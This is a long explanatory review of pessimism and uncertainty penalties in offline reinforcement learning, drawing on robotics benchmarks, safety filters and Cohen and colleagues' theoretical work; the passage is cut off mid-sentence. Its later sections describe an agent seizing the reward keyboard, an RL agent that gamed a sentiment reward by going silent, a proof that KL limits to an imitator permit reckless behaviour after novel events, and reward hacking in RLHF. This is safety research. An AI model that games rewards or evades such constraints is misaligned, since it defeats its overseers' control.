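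Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from the circling data, because the other methods also struggled. The theorem requires that some policy can stay within the remaining data, and deleting steps might leave no such policy. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and the team again chose settings by measuring the real costs.

### Hopping on the spot and hopping forward

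The Hopper agent trained on zero rewards scored 94.0, mostly by moving forward. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy, with a return of about −20 on this task, gets 0 and the reference expert, with a return of about 3,234, gets 100. A robot that stayed upright for 1,000 steps without getting anywhere would score about 31, so about 63 of the agent's 94 points came from moving forward, though nothing in its reward favoured movement. The agent hopped forward, as the robot does in the longest recordings in the medium data.

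On other datasets, pessimism produced something close to inaction. On Hopper's random data, the agent with zero rewards stayed upright for 714 steps and scored 22.6, almost exactly what it would earn by staying upright that long without moving forward. On the medium-replay data with the reversed reward, PSPI's robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps and scored 31.0. The early training attempts in these data probably include stretches of balancing on the spot.

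A pessimistic agent may therefore stand still if its dataset includes examples of surviving by doing so. In a related case, the ANYmal D robot froze under a heavy uncertainty penalty.

Hopping forward counts as familiar because Hopper's state lists the angles and speeds of the robot's parts but not how far it has travelled, so the nine-hundredth step can look just like the ninetieth. In the corridor, the state is the cell the robot occupies, so the same preference would keep the robot to recorded places. A pessimistic agent stays close to familiar examples of whatever its state describes, which may be a place, a posture or a way of moving.

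The theorem covers runs that start where the recordings start, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that has already been pushed or blown into states outside its data.

### New paths from old pieces

Pessimism isn't the same as copying the data, either. On Hopper's medium data, the behaviour cloning agent scored 53.3 and fell after about 540 steps. ATAC's agents lasted nearly twice as long with every wrong reward they were trained on, and Li and colleagues report that these agents moved visibly differently from the policy that produced the data.

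An agent can learn a route that no single recording contains by joining parts of different recordings. Suppose one recording goes from an entrance to a crossing and then to the lava, and another goes from a side room through the same crossing to the key. No recording goes from the entrance to the key, but together the two contain every step of that route. Bellman updates work on single steps, so they pass the key's value back to the crossing and from there to the entrance. A pessimistic agent can take the combined route without leaving the data support.

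The grid experiment did not require this, since 100 recordings already followed the whole route to the key. Hopper's random data are a better test. The recorded runs lasted 22 steps on average, but with the reversed reward ATAC's agents stayed upright for 959. They can't have done this by repeating typical runs, though some of the improvement may come from the network generalising to states near the recorded ones.

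A pessimistic agent ends up imitating the data when the data contain only one way to survive, as with expert data, or when the recorded behaviours all survive equally well and the reward is uninformative. For example, on HalfCheetah's medium data, ATAC trained with zero rewards scored 43.1, close to behaviour cloning's 42.2.

### Opening doors without a reason

The robot-arm tasks show most clearly that an agent can keep to its data and still change its environment. In Meta-World, an arm has to open doors, press buttons, push objects or close windows. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs with noise added to its actions. When a run reached the goal, it ended, and the goal was marked as a state where the agent stays forever. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps, and the data don't show what would have happened after that.

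With zero rewards, ATAC's agents opened the door in all test runs, compared with 81 per cent for behaviour cloning. The reversed reward favours delay, because each step gives a reward of at least zero until success ends the run. ATAC's agents still opened the door 95 per cent of the time. The test goals were new, so the agents were not simply repeating recorded movements.

| Success rate, ATAC | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
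|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 81% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Inserting a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Opening a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 69% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 71% | 73% | 72% | 71% |

On average, ATAC did no better than behaviour cloning, even with the true reward, so these tasks give little evidence that pessimism improves on the recorded behaviour. But agents without any useful reward still acted on their surroundings when the recorded controller did. Other algorithms were less consistent. Conservative Q-learning opened the door in 82 per cent of runs with the true reward, 7 per cent with zero rewards and none with the reversed reward.

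The result also depends on how the recorded runs end. Li and colleagues changed the environment so that success ended a run. In the original version, every run lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds, and the researchers note that such data generally have no positive bias. An agent with zero rewards would then have no particular reason to open the door or leave it shut.

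## When does keeping to the familiar mean acting on the world?

If the corridor robot does nothing, it stays in the same cell, which remains as familiar as before. But many environments change whether or not the agent acts. A one-legged robot tips over, a patient's blood sugar rises after a meal, and a badly stacked tower leans until it falls. In such environments, an agent that avoids unfamiliar states may have to act to stay in familiar ones. This is the main objection to the idea that pessimism makes agents stay put.

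### A shelf that might fall

Suppose a robot works in a storeroom with a leaning shelf. Idling earns a reward of 1 per step, but the shelf has a 20 per cent chance of falling on each idle step. The operators stopped recording whenever it fell, so the data include the falls but nothing after them. The robot can also hold the shelf, which earns 0 and stops it from falling on that step.

Under MOReL's HALT rule, the agent plans as if a fallen shelf cost $\kappa$ on every later step, forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth $-10\kappa$. The value $V$ of idling at every step therefore satisfies

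$$V=1+0.9\,\big(0.8\,V-0.2\times 10\kappa\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1-1.8\,\kappa}{0.28}$$

Holding the shelf on every step has a value of 0, so the robot holds it once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.56. The value of $\kappa$ in MOReL's theorem is 1 here, so the robot holds the shelf.

| $\kappa$ | Idling | Holding, if the operators sometimes did it | Holding, if they never did |
|---|---|---|---|
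| 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 1 | −2.9 | 0 | −9 |
| 2 | −9.3 | 0 | −18 |

The result changes if no operator ever held the shelf. Holding is then an unknown action, which leads straight to HALT and is worth $-9\kappa$. When $\kappa = 1$, holding is worth −9 and idling about −2.9, so the robot idles. Idling has the higher value at every $\kappa$ because it only risks leading to HALT, while holding leads there for certain.

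Pessimism therefore leads to control when the world would drift out of familiar states if the agent left it alone, and the means of preventing the drift are familiar. The data must also show the drift. If the operators had deleted every recording that ended in a fall, the learned model would predict a steady shelf and the robot would idle.

The amount of drift matters too. If $p$ is the chance of a fall on each idle step, the robot holds the shelf when $\kappa$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma p)$. With $\kappa = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, $p$ must exceed 11 per cent. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers that threshold to about 1 per cent, because the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

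This holds even if a fallen shelf does no harm. If the robot could keep idling beside it and earning 1 per step, the true value of idling would be 10, and the robot gives that up to prevent an undocumented change.

### Looking ahead to the least familiar step

Both conditions appear in work on controllers that have to stay close to their training data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that a familiar step can lead to an unfamiliar place, as the lava route did in the grid. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of a state-action pair, which measures how common the pair is in the data.

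Their solution borrows from control theory, where a *Lyapunov function* assigns each state an energy that a controller can always keep from rising. A *Lyapunov density model* scores a step by the rarest step that the agent will have to take later, if it continues as well as possible:

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Suppose one action has a density of 0.2 but forces a later step with a density of 0.01, while another has a density of 0.1 and lets the agent continue at 0.1 indefinitely. A rule based only on the next step's density selects the first action. The Lyapunov density model gives the first action a score of 4.6 and the second a score of 2.3. Lower scores are better, so the model selects the second.

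An algorithm can learn $G$ from recorded transitions in much the same way as Q-learning. The update replaces the sum of rewards with a maximum:

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\}$$

If $G$ is accurate and the environment is deterministic, an agent that starts below some threshold of $G$ can stay below it forever, but one that starts above it may have no way to get below it and stay there. Kang and colleagues give an example of a familiar state from which the system inevitably moves outside the data.

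One of their examples shows how much effort it can take to keep to the familiar. An agent that plans ten steps ahead starts at 0 on a number line and earns 1 for each step right, −1 for each step left and 0 for resting. The data contain steps right from 0 to 10 and steps left from 0 to −10. At −10 they show the agent resting, but at 10 the recorded actions are so scattered that each is very rare. A planner that requires every planned step to be common goes right, because the next ten steps all qualify. After the first step, the data contain only further steps right, so the agent ends up at 10, where no action is common. A planner that uses $G$ goes left, losing 10 in reward, and rests at −10. With a ten-step horizon, even a perfect model of the environment would not have prevented the first planner's mistake.

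Kang and colleagues also studied a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. In one dataset, the actions were random and mostly close to zero. Strong corrections were rare, so the agent could stay among common state-action pairs only in a very small region around the centre. In the other dataset, a noisy controller had been steadying the system, and the agent could stay among common pairs across most of the region the data covered well. The system's drift was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the steadying actions were familiar.

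They then used the score to constrain a planner with a learned model in three simulated tasks: moving Hopper to different target positions, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and keeping a diabetic patient's blood sugar near a target. With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov density model earned more reward on all three tasks than constraining density alone, constraining ensemble disagreement, or using no constraint.

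Hopper's behaviour depended on the threshold. With a loose constraint it fell over, with a moderate one it hopped to the target, and with the strictest one it stood still. Even then the constraint didn't make it passive, because a one-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance to stand.

Of the three tasks, only the blood sugar task requires the controller to steady something outside its own body or vehicle. However, the controller was already rewarded for keeping blood sugar near a target. The result shows that the constraint helped with this, but it can't show that a preference for familiar states would have produced the behaviour without the reward.

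### Making unfamiliar states less attractive

The algorithm in *Dealing with the Unknown*, called PessORL, tries to lead an agent back to familiar states by changing their values. It keeps conservative Q-learning's two pushes on actions and adds two on states:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\phi}[V(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}[V(s)]\Big)$$

The first term lowers the values of states drawn from a distribution $\phi$, the second raises the values of recorded states, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of both. An ensemble of models estimates the uncertainty $u(s)$ of each state, and $\phi(s)$ is proportional to $u(s)\,e^{V(s)}$. The first term therefore mainly lowers the values of states that are both unfamiliar and highly valued.

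Suppose a recorded state has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a value of 5, and two unfamiliar states, with values of 6 and 2, each have an uncertainty of 0.8. About 94 per cent of the downward push goes to the unfamiliar state worth 6. The one worth 2 gets less than 2 per cent, since its low value already makes the agent unlikely to seek it out.

Two theorems support the method. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, unfamiliar states have a lower average value than recorded ones. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to $\alpha$, the weight on conservative Q-learning's own penalty, the learned values are lower bounds on the true ones. Getting both guarantees probably requires a large $\alpha$ as well, which makes the agent more pessimistic about actions.

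Neither theorem shows that the agent will return to familiar states after leaving them. Lowering the value of an unfamiliar state makes the agent less likely to enter it, but an agent already there, like the robot in the closet, still has to guess which action leads out.

The best test of this uses simulated mazes. The training data were about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same starting point to the same goal, and the test runs began at random points. PessORL earned more reward than conservative Q-learning, behaviour cloning and the other baselines in both the hard and the very hard maze, though each result averages only three training runs. The agent evidently generalised well enough to reach the goal from places outside the data. But the goal lay in the area the data covered, so a policy that had only learned the direction of the goal would also have returned to familiar ground.

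On standard simulated robots, PessORL scored higher than conservative Q-learning on 15 of 16 datasets. It scored 76.4 against 63.0 on Hopper's medium data and 85.3 against 51.3 on the ant's, but many of the other differences were within the variation between training runs. Behaviour cloning did better than PessORL on some datasets with expert runs, such as HalfCheetah's expert data, where it scored 94.2 against 71.3. The developers attribute this to overly low value estimates. These scores provide little evidence about recovery, because the test runs did not deliberately begin in unfamiliar states.

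Penalising unrecorded actions can rule out the ones that would restore control, as in the storeroom where nobody had ever held the shelf. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) presents DOSER, an algorithm that applies penalties more selectively. It trains two diffusion models (networks that learn a distribution by removing noise from examples), one on recorded actions and one on recorded states. It uses them to detect unfamiliar actions and sort them before deciding which to penalise. A useful action missing from the data might then escape the penalty, provided the algorithm evaluates its outcome correctly.

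### Practising the way back

*Out-of-distribution state correction* trains the policy on how to return, so it doesn't depend on the network guessing a good action. Mao and colleagues, whose work on HalfCheetah showed conservative Q-learning drifting into states outside its data, developed a method called SCAS. It adds random noise to a recorded state $s$ to produce a nearby unfamiliar state $\hat s$. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy's action would lead from there, and training moves that prediction towards $s'$, the state that followed $s$ in the data. The policy minimises

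$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\ \big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\Big]$$

alongside its usual objective of choosing high-value actions.

Suppose a robot on a line has data that include a step from position 2 to position 3. If noise puts it at 2.4, SCAS trains it to move 0.6 instead of 1, so that it arrives at 3. The exponential gives more weight to steps that led to states of higher value. With an $\alpha$ of 1, a step that raised the value by 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one that left it unchanged, and a step that lowered it by 1 counts 0.37 times as much.

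That weighting was crucial. Earlier methods, such as SDC and OSR, guided the agent back to recorded states regardless of their value, which is a poor idea when much of the data shows bad behaviour. Unlike SCAS, those methods also needed conservative Q-learning's penalty to keep their value estimates from diverging.

Using the same settings on every dataset, SCAS averaged 67.5 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 59.9 for implicit Q-learning, 59.6 for SDC and 59.1 for conservative Q-learning. Nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over SDC came from Hopper, a robot that falls easily. SCAS did no better than SDC on Walker2d, which can also fall, so the Hopper result is weak evidence that returning to familiar states matters most for robots that fall easily.

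Mao and colleagues tested recovery more directly by adding noise to the robot's actions during some steps of each test run. SCAS beat conservative Q-learning, SDC and a policy-constraint method at every level of disturbance, and its scores fell less as the disturbances increased. Its training is limited to states close to recorded ones, where the learned model is still fairly accurate. A robot that someone carried into a closet missing from the data would be far outside that range.

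*RAD* (2025) tested larger shifts. Its agent retrieves good states from the data and uses them as targets. The researchers trained agents on medium-replay data but started the test runs in states from the random datasets:

| Score | Conservative Q-learning | MOPO | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37.9 | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Hopper | 63.6 | 39.5 | 90.2 |
| Walker2d | 50.6 | 78.6 | 85.8 |

Retrieving familiar targets helped most on Hopper, while MOPO did best on HalfCheetah, which can't fall. But medium-replay data include a robot's clumsy early training, so some of these starting states may not have been very unfamiliar.

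In all of these recovery tests, the agent corrects its own posture or position, whereas the robot in the shelf example has to alter its surroundings.

### Putting objects back where they belong

Some robots rearrange their surroundings to make them familiar, though not because of an uncertainty penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) describes a robot that learned by imitation to pick up a bottle from one part of a table. When someone puts the bottle elsewhere, a second policy moves it back to the familiar part, and the imitation-learned policy takes over.

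The second policy estimates how common each position of the object was in the training data, then moves the object in the direction in which that estimate rises fastest. It learns how to move the object from the same data as the first policy, with every movement expressed relative to the object's position. Pushing a bottle is therefore a familiar action even where the bottle has never stood, so the method meets the second condition in the shelf example by design. Gao and colleagues report a 77.7 per cent improvement over the original policy when objects start in unfamiliar positions. The method assumes rigid objects of known shape and corrects only their positions.

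*Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) applies the same idea to whole scenes. Its algorithm, ReSET, decides whether a scene needs changing, predicts what a person would do to simplify it, and converts that into robot movements. If an object is hidden behind others, for example, the robot clears the view before starting its task. ReSET learns from videos of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. Dai and colleagues report that it performs more reliably than policies trained on the same total amount of data without this preparation.

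These robots show that returning the world to a familiar state can be a useful skill. But their designers gave them that goal, so the robots don't show that aversion to uncertainty would lead an agent to adopt it.

### When uncertainty itself counts as failure

The closest published case uses an uncertainty estimate as a reason to intervene. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a *safety filter* that overrides another controller when that controller's next action looks too dangerous. The filter learns a model of the environment from camera images. It treats an outcome as a failure if people have labelled it as one, such as a fallen block, or if the model's epistemic uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. The filter sets this threshold using held-out recordings, so that it rarely flags familiar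 steps by mistake.

UNISafe then estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. Like a Lyapunov density model, it tracks the worst moment ahead instead of adding up rewards. If the estimated distance from failure gets too small, a fallback policy takes over and steers the robot away.

Seo and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden strip on either side, so the data contained no failures. Using uncertainty alone, UNISafe still identified the unsafe states with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones) of 94 per cent. Both conditions hold, since the car drifts towards the unfamiliar strip unless it turns, and the data contain plenty of steering.

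In a second test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and a measure that also includes chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

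Treating uncertainty as failure reduced real failures by a third compared with the filter that used only labelled failures. It also made the arm run out of time more often, which is closer to staying put. Timeouts increased much more when the uncertainty measure included chance as well as lack of knowledge, because the filter then blocked many well-understood steps. The balance between steadier handling and inaction thus depended on how well the penalty measured uncertainty.

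On a real robot playing Jenga, the UNISafe filter corrected a human operator's erratic movements before they could bring down the tower. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded sequences that had ended in a collapse, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty.

The tower is part of the robot's surroundings, so this comes close to the shelf example. But the robot touches the blocks because its task requires it, and the data included 90 labelled collapses, so uncertainty wasn't the only reason a collapse counted as bad. The experiments don't show whether the filter would make the robot steady a tower it had no other reason to touch. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

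*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a later method that adjusts for model errors during use. Its filter compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and uses the size of recent errors to decide how many other possible states to guard against. It judges safety by the worst of those states. The filter can therefore become more or less cautious as the errors change, whereas standard offline training uses fixed penalties. It is still meant to avoid failure, and it does not reward the robot for making its surroundings easier to predict.

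*Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, gives a reason not to expect recovery to appear by itself. The robot's learned policy sharpened behaviour seen in training, and several other techniques made it favour actions known to work, but none of these taught it to escape from unfamiliar situations. The only reliable source of recovery was a person stepping in, which worked on the real robot but not in simulation. The techniques weren't uncertainty penalties, but they show that a strong preference for known behaviour doesn't teach a robot how to return to it.

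No published experiment seems to show an agent altering its surroundings because of an uncertainty penalty alone. The robot arms that opened doors without a useful reward come close and illustrate the survival instinct, but those doors moved only when the arm moved them. Surprise-minimising agents don't show it either, because their designers reward them for predictability itself, while a pessimistic agent has some other reward and only a penalty for unfamiliarity.

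A direct test could use something like the leaning shelf. Researchers would give the agent no reward for keeping the shelf upright, train it with and without the penalty, and count how often it holds the shelf. They would then repeat the test with a shelf that never falls, and again with data in which nobody holds the shelf. If the two conditions are right, holding should be common only when the penalty is on, the shelf can fall, and the data include someone holding it.

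## Can pessimism keep more capable agents from doing unprecedented things?

The designers of a capable agent can't list in advance every disaster it might cause. Deleting unsafe steps from the data, as in the SafetyGymnasium tests, deals only with harms that someone has already recognised. An agent that avoided everything unprecedented would also avoid any disaster that had never happened before, including those nobody had thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that provably comes close to this.

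### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent learns while it acts and is never reset. It considers a large set of *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to its actions. The environment's response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent may never see the same state twice, which would make counting visits to states useless. The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step.

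A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. The agent adds world-models to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across the set. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 25, 11 and 4 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.8 the set contains the top two models, and with $\beta$ at 0.95 it contains the top three. This is the maxmin rule applied to a set that changes as the agent learns.

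An agent this cautious explores very little, so it also has a mentor, a person or policy known to be safe, who can choose actions on its behalf. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.7, the agent's worst case is 0.4 and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15 per cent of the time. It always defers when its own worst-case value is zero.

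Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

Suppose neither the robot in the corridor nor its mentor has ever opened the side door. The safety proof uses a copy of the true world-model that is identical until someone opens the door, after which the reward is zero forever. The robot's observations fit both models equally well, so the copy's probability stays at a constant fraction of the original's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy is always in the set, and opening the door has a worst-case value of zero. The robot then does something else, or asks the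 mentor if every action's worst case is zero. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall to zero, so the worst case can't stay at zero for every action forever.

The same argument applies to any event $E$ that the world-models can detect:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true world-model, and $c_E$ is the copy's probability as a fraction of the original's. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.01, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99995 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. If $w(\mu)$ is instead one in a million, $\beta$ must be within one ten-billionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

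MOReL also assigns the worst outcome to untried actions, through its HALT state, but its set of unknown actions never changes during training. Here, if the mentor opens the door once and a positive reward follows, the reward refutes the copy, and the robot may open the door itself from then on.

The theorem doesn't rule out every new event. Every moment is new in some detail. For example, it may be the first time the robot's count of waits in cell 2 has reached 417. If the agent's prior favours world-models with short descriptions, a model that reacts to a complicated event starts with a lower probability, so $c_E$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.99995$ and $w(\mu) = 0.5$, the bound is uninformative for any event whose $c_E$ is below one in 10,000.

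Running the agent would take far too much computation. To choose one action, Cohen and Hutter's algorithm goes through every possible future until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 459 steps. Even with two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there would be about $10^{276}$ futures, and the algorithm evaluates them under every world-model in the set. The performance results also set no limit on how long the agent could take to match its mentor.

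Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose operators enter the reward at a keyboard. The agent's experience fits a world-model in which the reward is whatever someone types, and also one in which the reward is the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard has a high value in the first model and a low value in the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would refrain. They offer this as an informal argument, and advise readers to take the danger of tampering more seriously than the argument that pessimism would prevent it.

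### Why closeness to an imitator isn't enough

A cheaper approach trains an agent for reward but penalises it for acting differently from someone trustworthy. The usual measure is the KL divergence, here between two policies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

If the trusted policy $\tau$ takes an action one time in a thousand and the agent always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). If the trusted policy never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence therefore forbids anything the trusted policy would never do.

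However, designers don't have a formula for the trusted person's policy, only a model trained to imitate the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the person. Suppose a person never opens the side door, but the imitator opens it once in a thousand times because its training data can't rule out that the person would. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. A peer-reviewed version by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) makes the same argument.

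The main theorem is about what happens when something new occurs. Its proof uses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which is a weighted average of all computable models of the person. Each extra bit of program length halves a model's initial weight. Every model has a twin that behaves identically until some event $E$ and then pursues the highest possible reward. The twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, enough to describe the event and the reward and to include a fixed amount of code, so its initial weight is $2^{\Delta}$ times smaller. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.

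Once $E$ happens, the imitator gives a weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the twins, the people who now do whatever earns the most reward. An agent that acts like the twins therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits in total. If $\Delta$ is 20, the twins have about a millionth of the weight, and the total divergence is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, whether the agent goes on for a hundred steps or a million.

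The 2024 proof uses the same device that kept Cohen and Hutter's agent safe in the 2020 proof, but with the opposite effect. In the 2020 proof, the copies are worlds that turn bad after a new event, and the agent avoids the event because it plans for the worst of them. In the 2024 proof, the copies are people who turn reckless after a new event. The penalty averages over these copies, so the agent can be reckless too and incur only a small penalty.

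More training data barely helps. Seeing more of the person's actions affects the bound only because fewer simple events are left that haven't already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can wait for a simple new event, such as the first day the building is empty.

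Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. If an agent may move 1 per cent of its probability, it moves that entire 1 per cent to the actions with the highest reward, even when the imitation is perfect. KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the imitation.

The argument assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find strategies that achieve it. It also concerns an ideal imitator, which no one can build. Cohen and colleagues treat that ideal as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so they expect the problem to matter more as real systems improve.

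### A teacher that stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model whose base version only predicts text. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

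With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying quiet used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence but couldn't always get empty replies.

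With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always adopt a behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a hesitant student. They then had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs in which the teacher with less reward training won.

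| | Base model against 10 nats | Base model against 20 nats | 10 nats against 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 85% | 89% | 82% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 71% | 96% | 86% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. The average can therefore be low even when behaviour changes completely after a start with high divergence.

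The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple behaviour with little divergence from the imitator's own predictions. It doesn't confirm that reward-seeking behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons peculiar to this reward. The sample is also small, with three agents trained at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because it learned to get much less reward. Mixtral learned from text in general, not from one trusted teacher, so nobody can check how often the person it imitates would have stayed silent.

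### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

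Suppose two equally plausible models of the corridor robot's operator differ about the door:

| | Step right | Wait | Open the door | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that always opened the door would diverge from the average by 3 nats, which a modest limit would allow, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator would be infinite. If the set contains the true model of the operator, the pessimistic imitator gives no action a higher probability than the operator would, so limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as setting the same limit on divergence from the operator. The set can be made large enough to contain the true model at every step with any desired probability below 1. Requests for help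 also become rare, because the cubes of their probabilities at each step have a finite sum over all time.

Nobody has tested this remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble of imitators might be a step in the right direction, but that they wouldn't rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

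On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people can often judge results even when they couldn't have chosen the steps, and would reward a malaria cure reached through actions they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent has more freedom because it can use any pattern that its evidence makes sufficiently certain, and Cohen and Hutter suspect that people miss many such patterns.

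*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the most direct follow-up, returns to the agent with a mentor but drops the worst-case calculation. The agent maximises expected reward, averaged in the ordinary way over its world-models, but it believes that rewards could be as low as $-L$, while real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose $L$ is 99 and the familiar plan earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme has a probability $p$ of giving −99 forever and otherwise earns 1 per step. Its expected reward per step is $1-100p$, so the agent declines it if $p$ is above one in a thousand. If even the best option is worth −1 or less, the mentor takes over until the agent's estimates recover. An agent can therefore avoid novelty without being averse to ambiguity if it believes that the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.

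Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no simple event happens for the first time while the agent is following its own plan, and that the agent learns to compete with the best of several mentors. Unlike the 2020 bound, their safety bound doesn't get worse when the environment is complex. They also bound the rate of learning, but when $L$ is 99, one term is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee until the agent has taken about 200 trillion steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule still gives the mentor about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step and about 26 per cent around the billionth. Like its predecessor, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly.

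### Penalties and pessimistic rewards in language models

Developers of language models use simpler forms of both ideas. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model overrates some answers, and training leads the language model to produce more of them, just as the corridor robot headed for the door because its estimated value was too high. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation.

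The common countermeasure is a penalty for leaving a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it, the reward arrives only at the last token, while every token carries a penalty for its divergence from the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that this objective favours. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, it is

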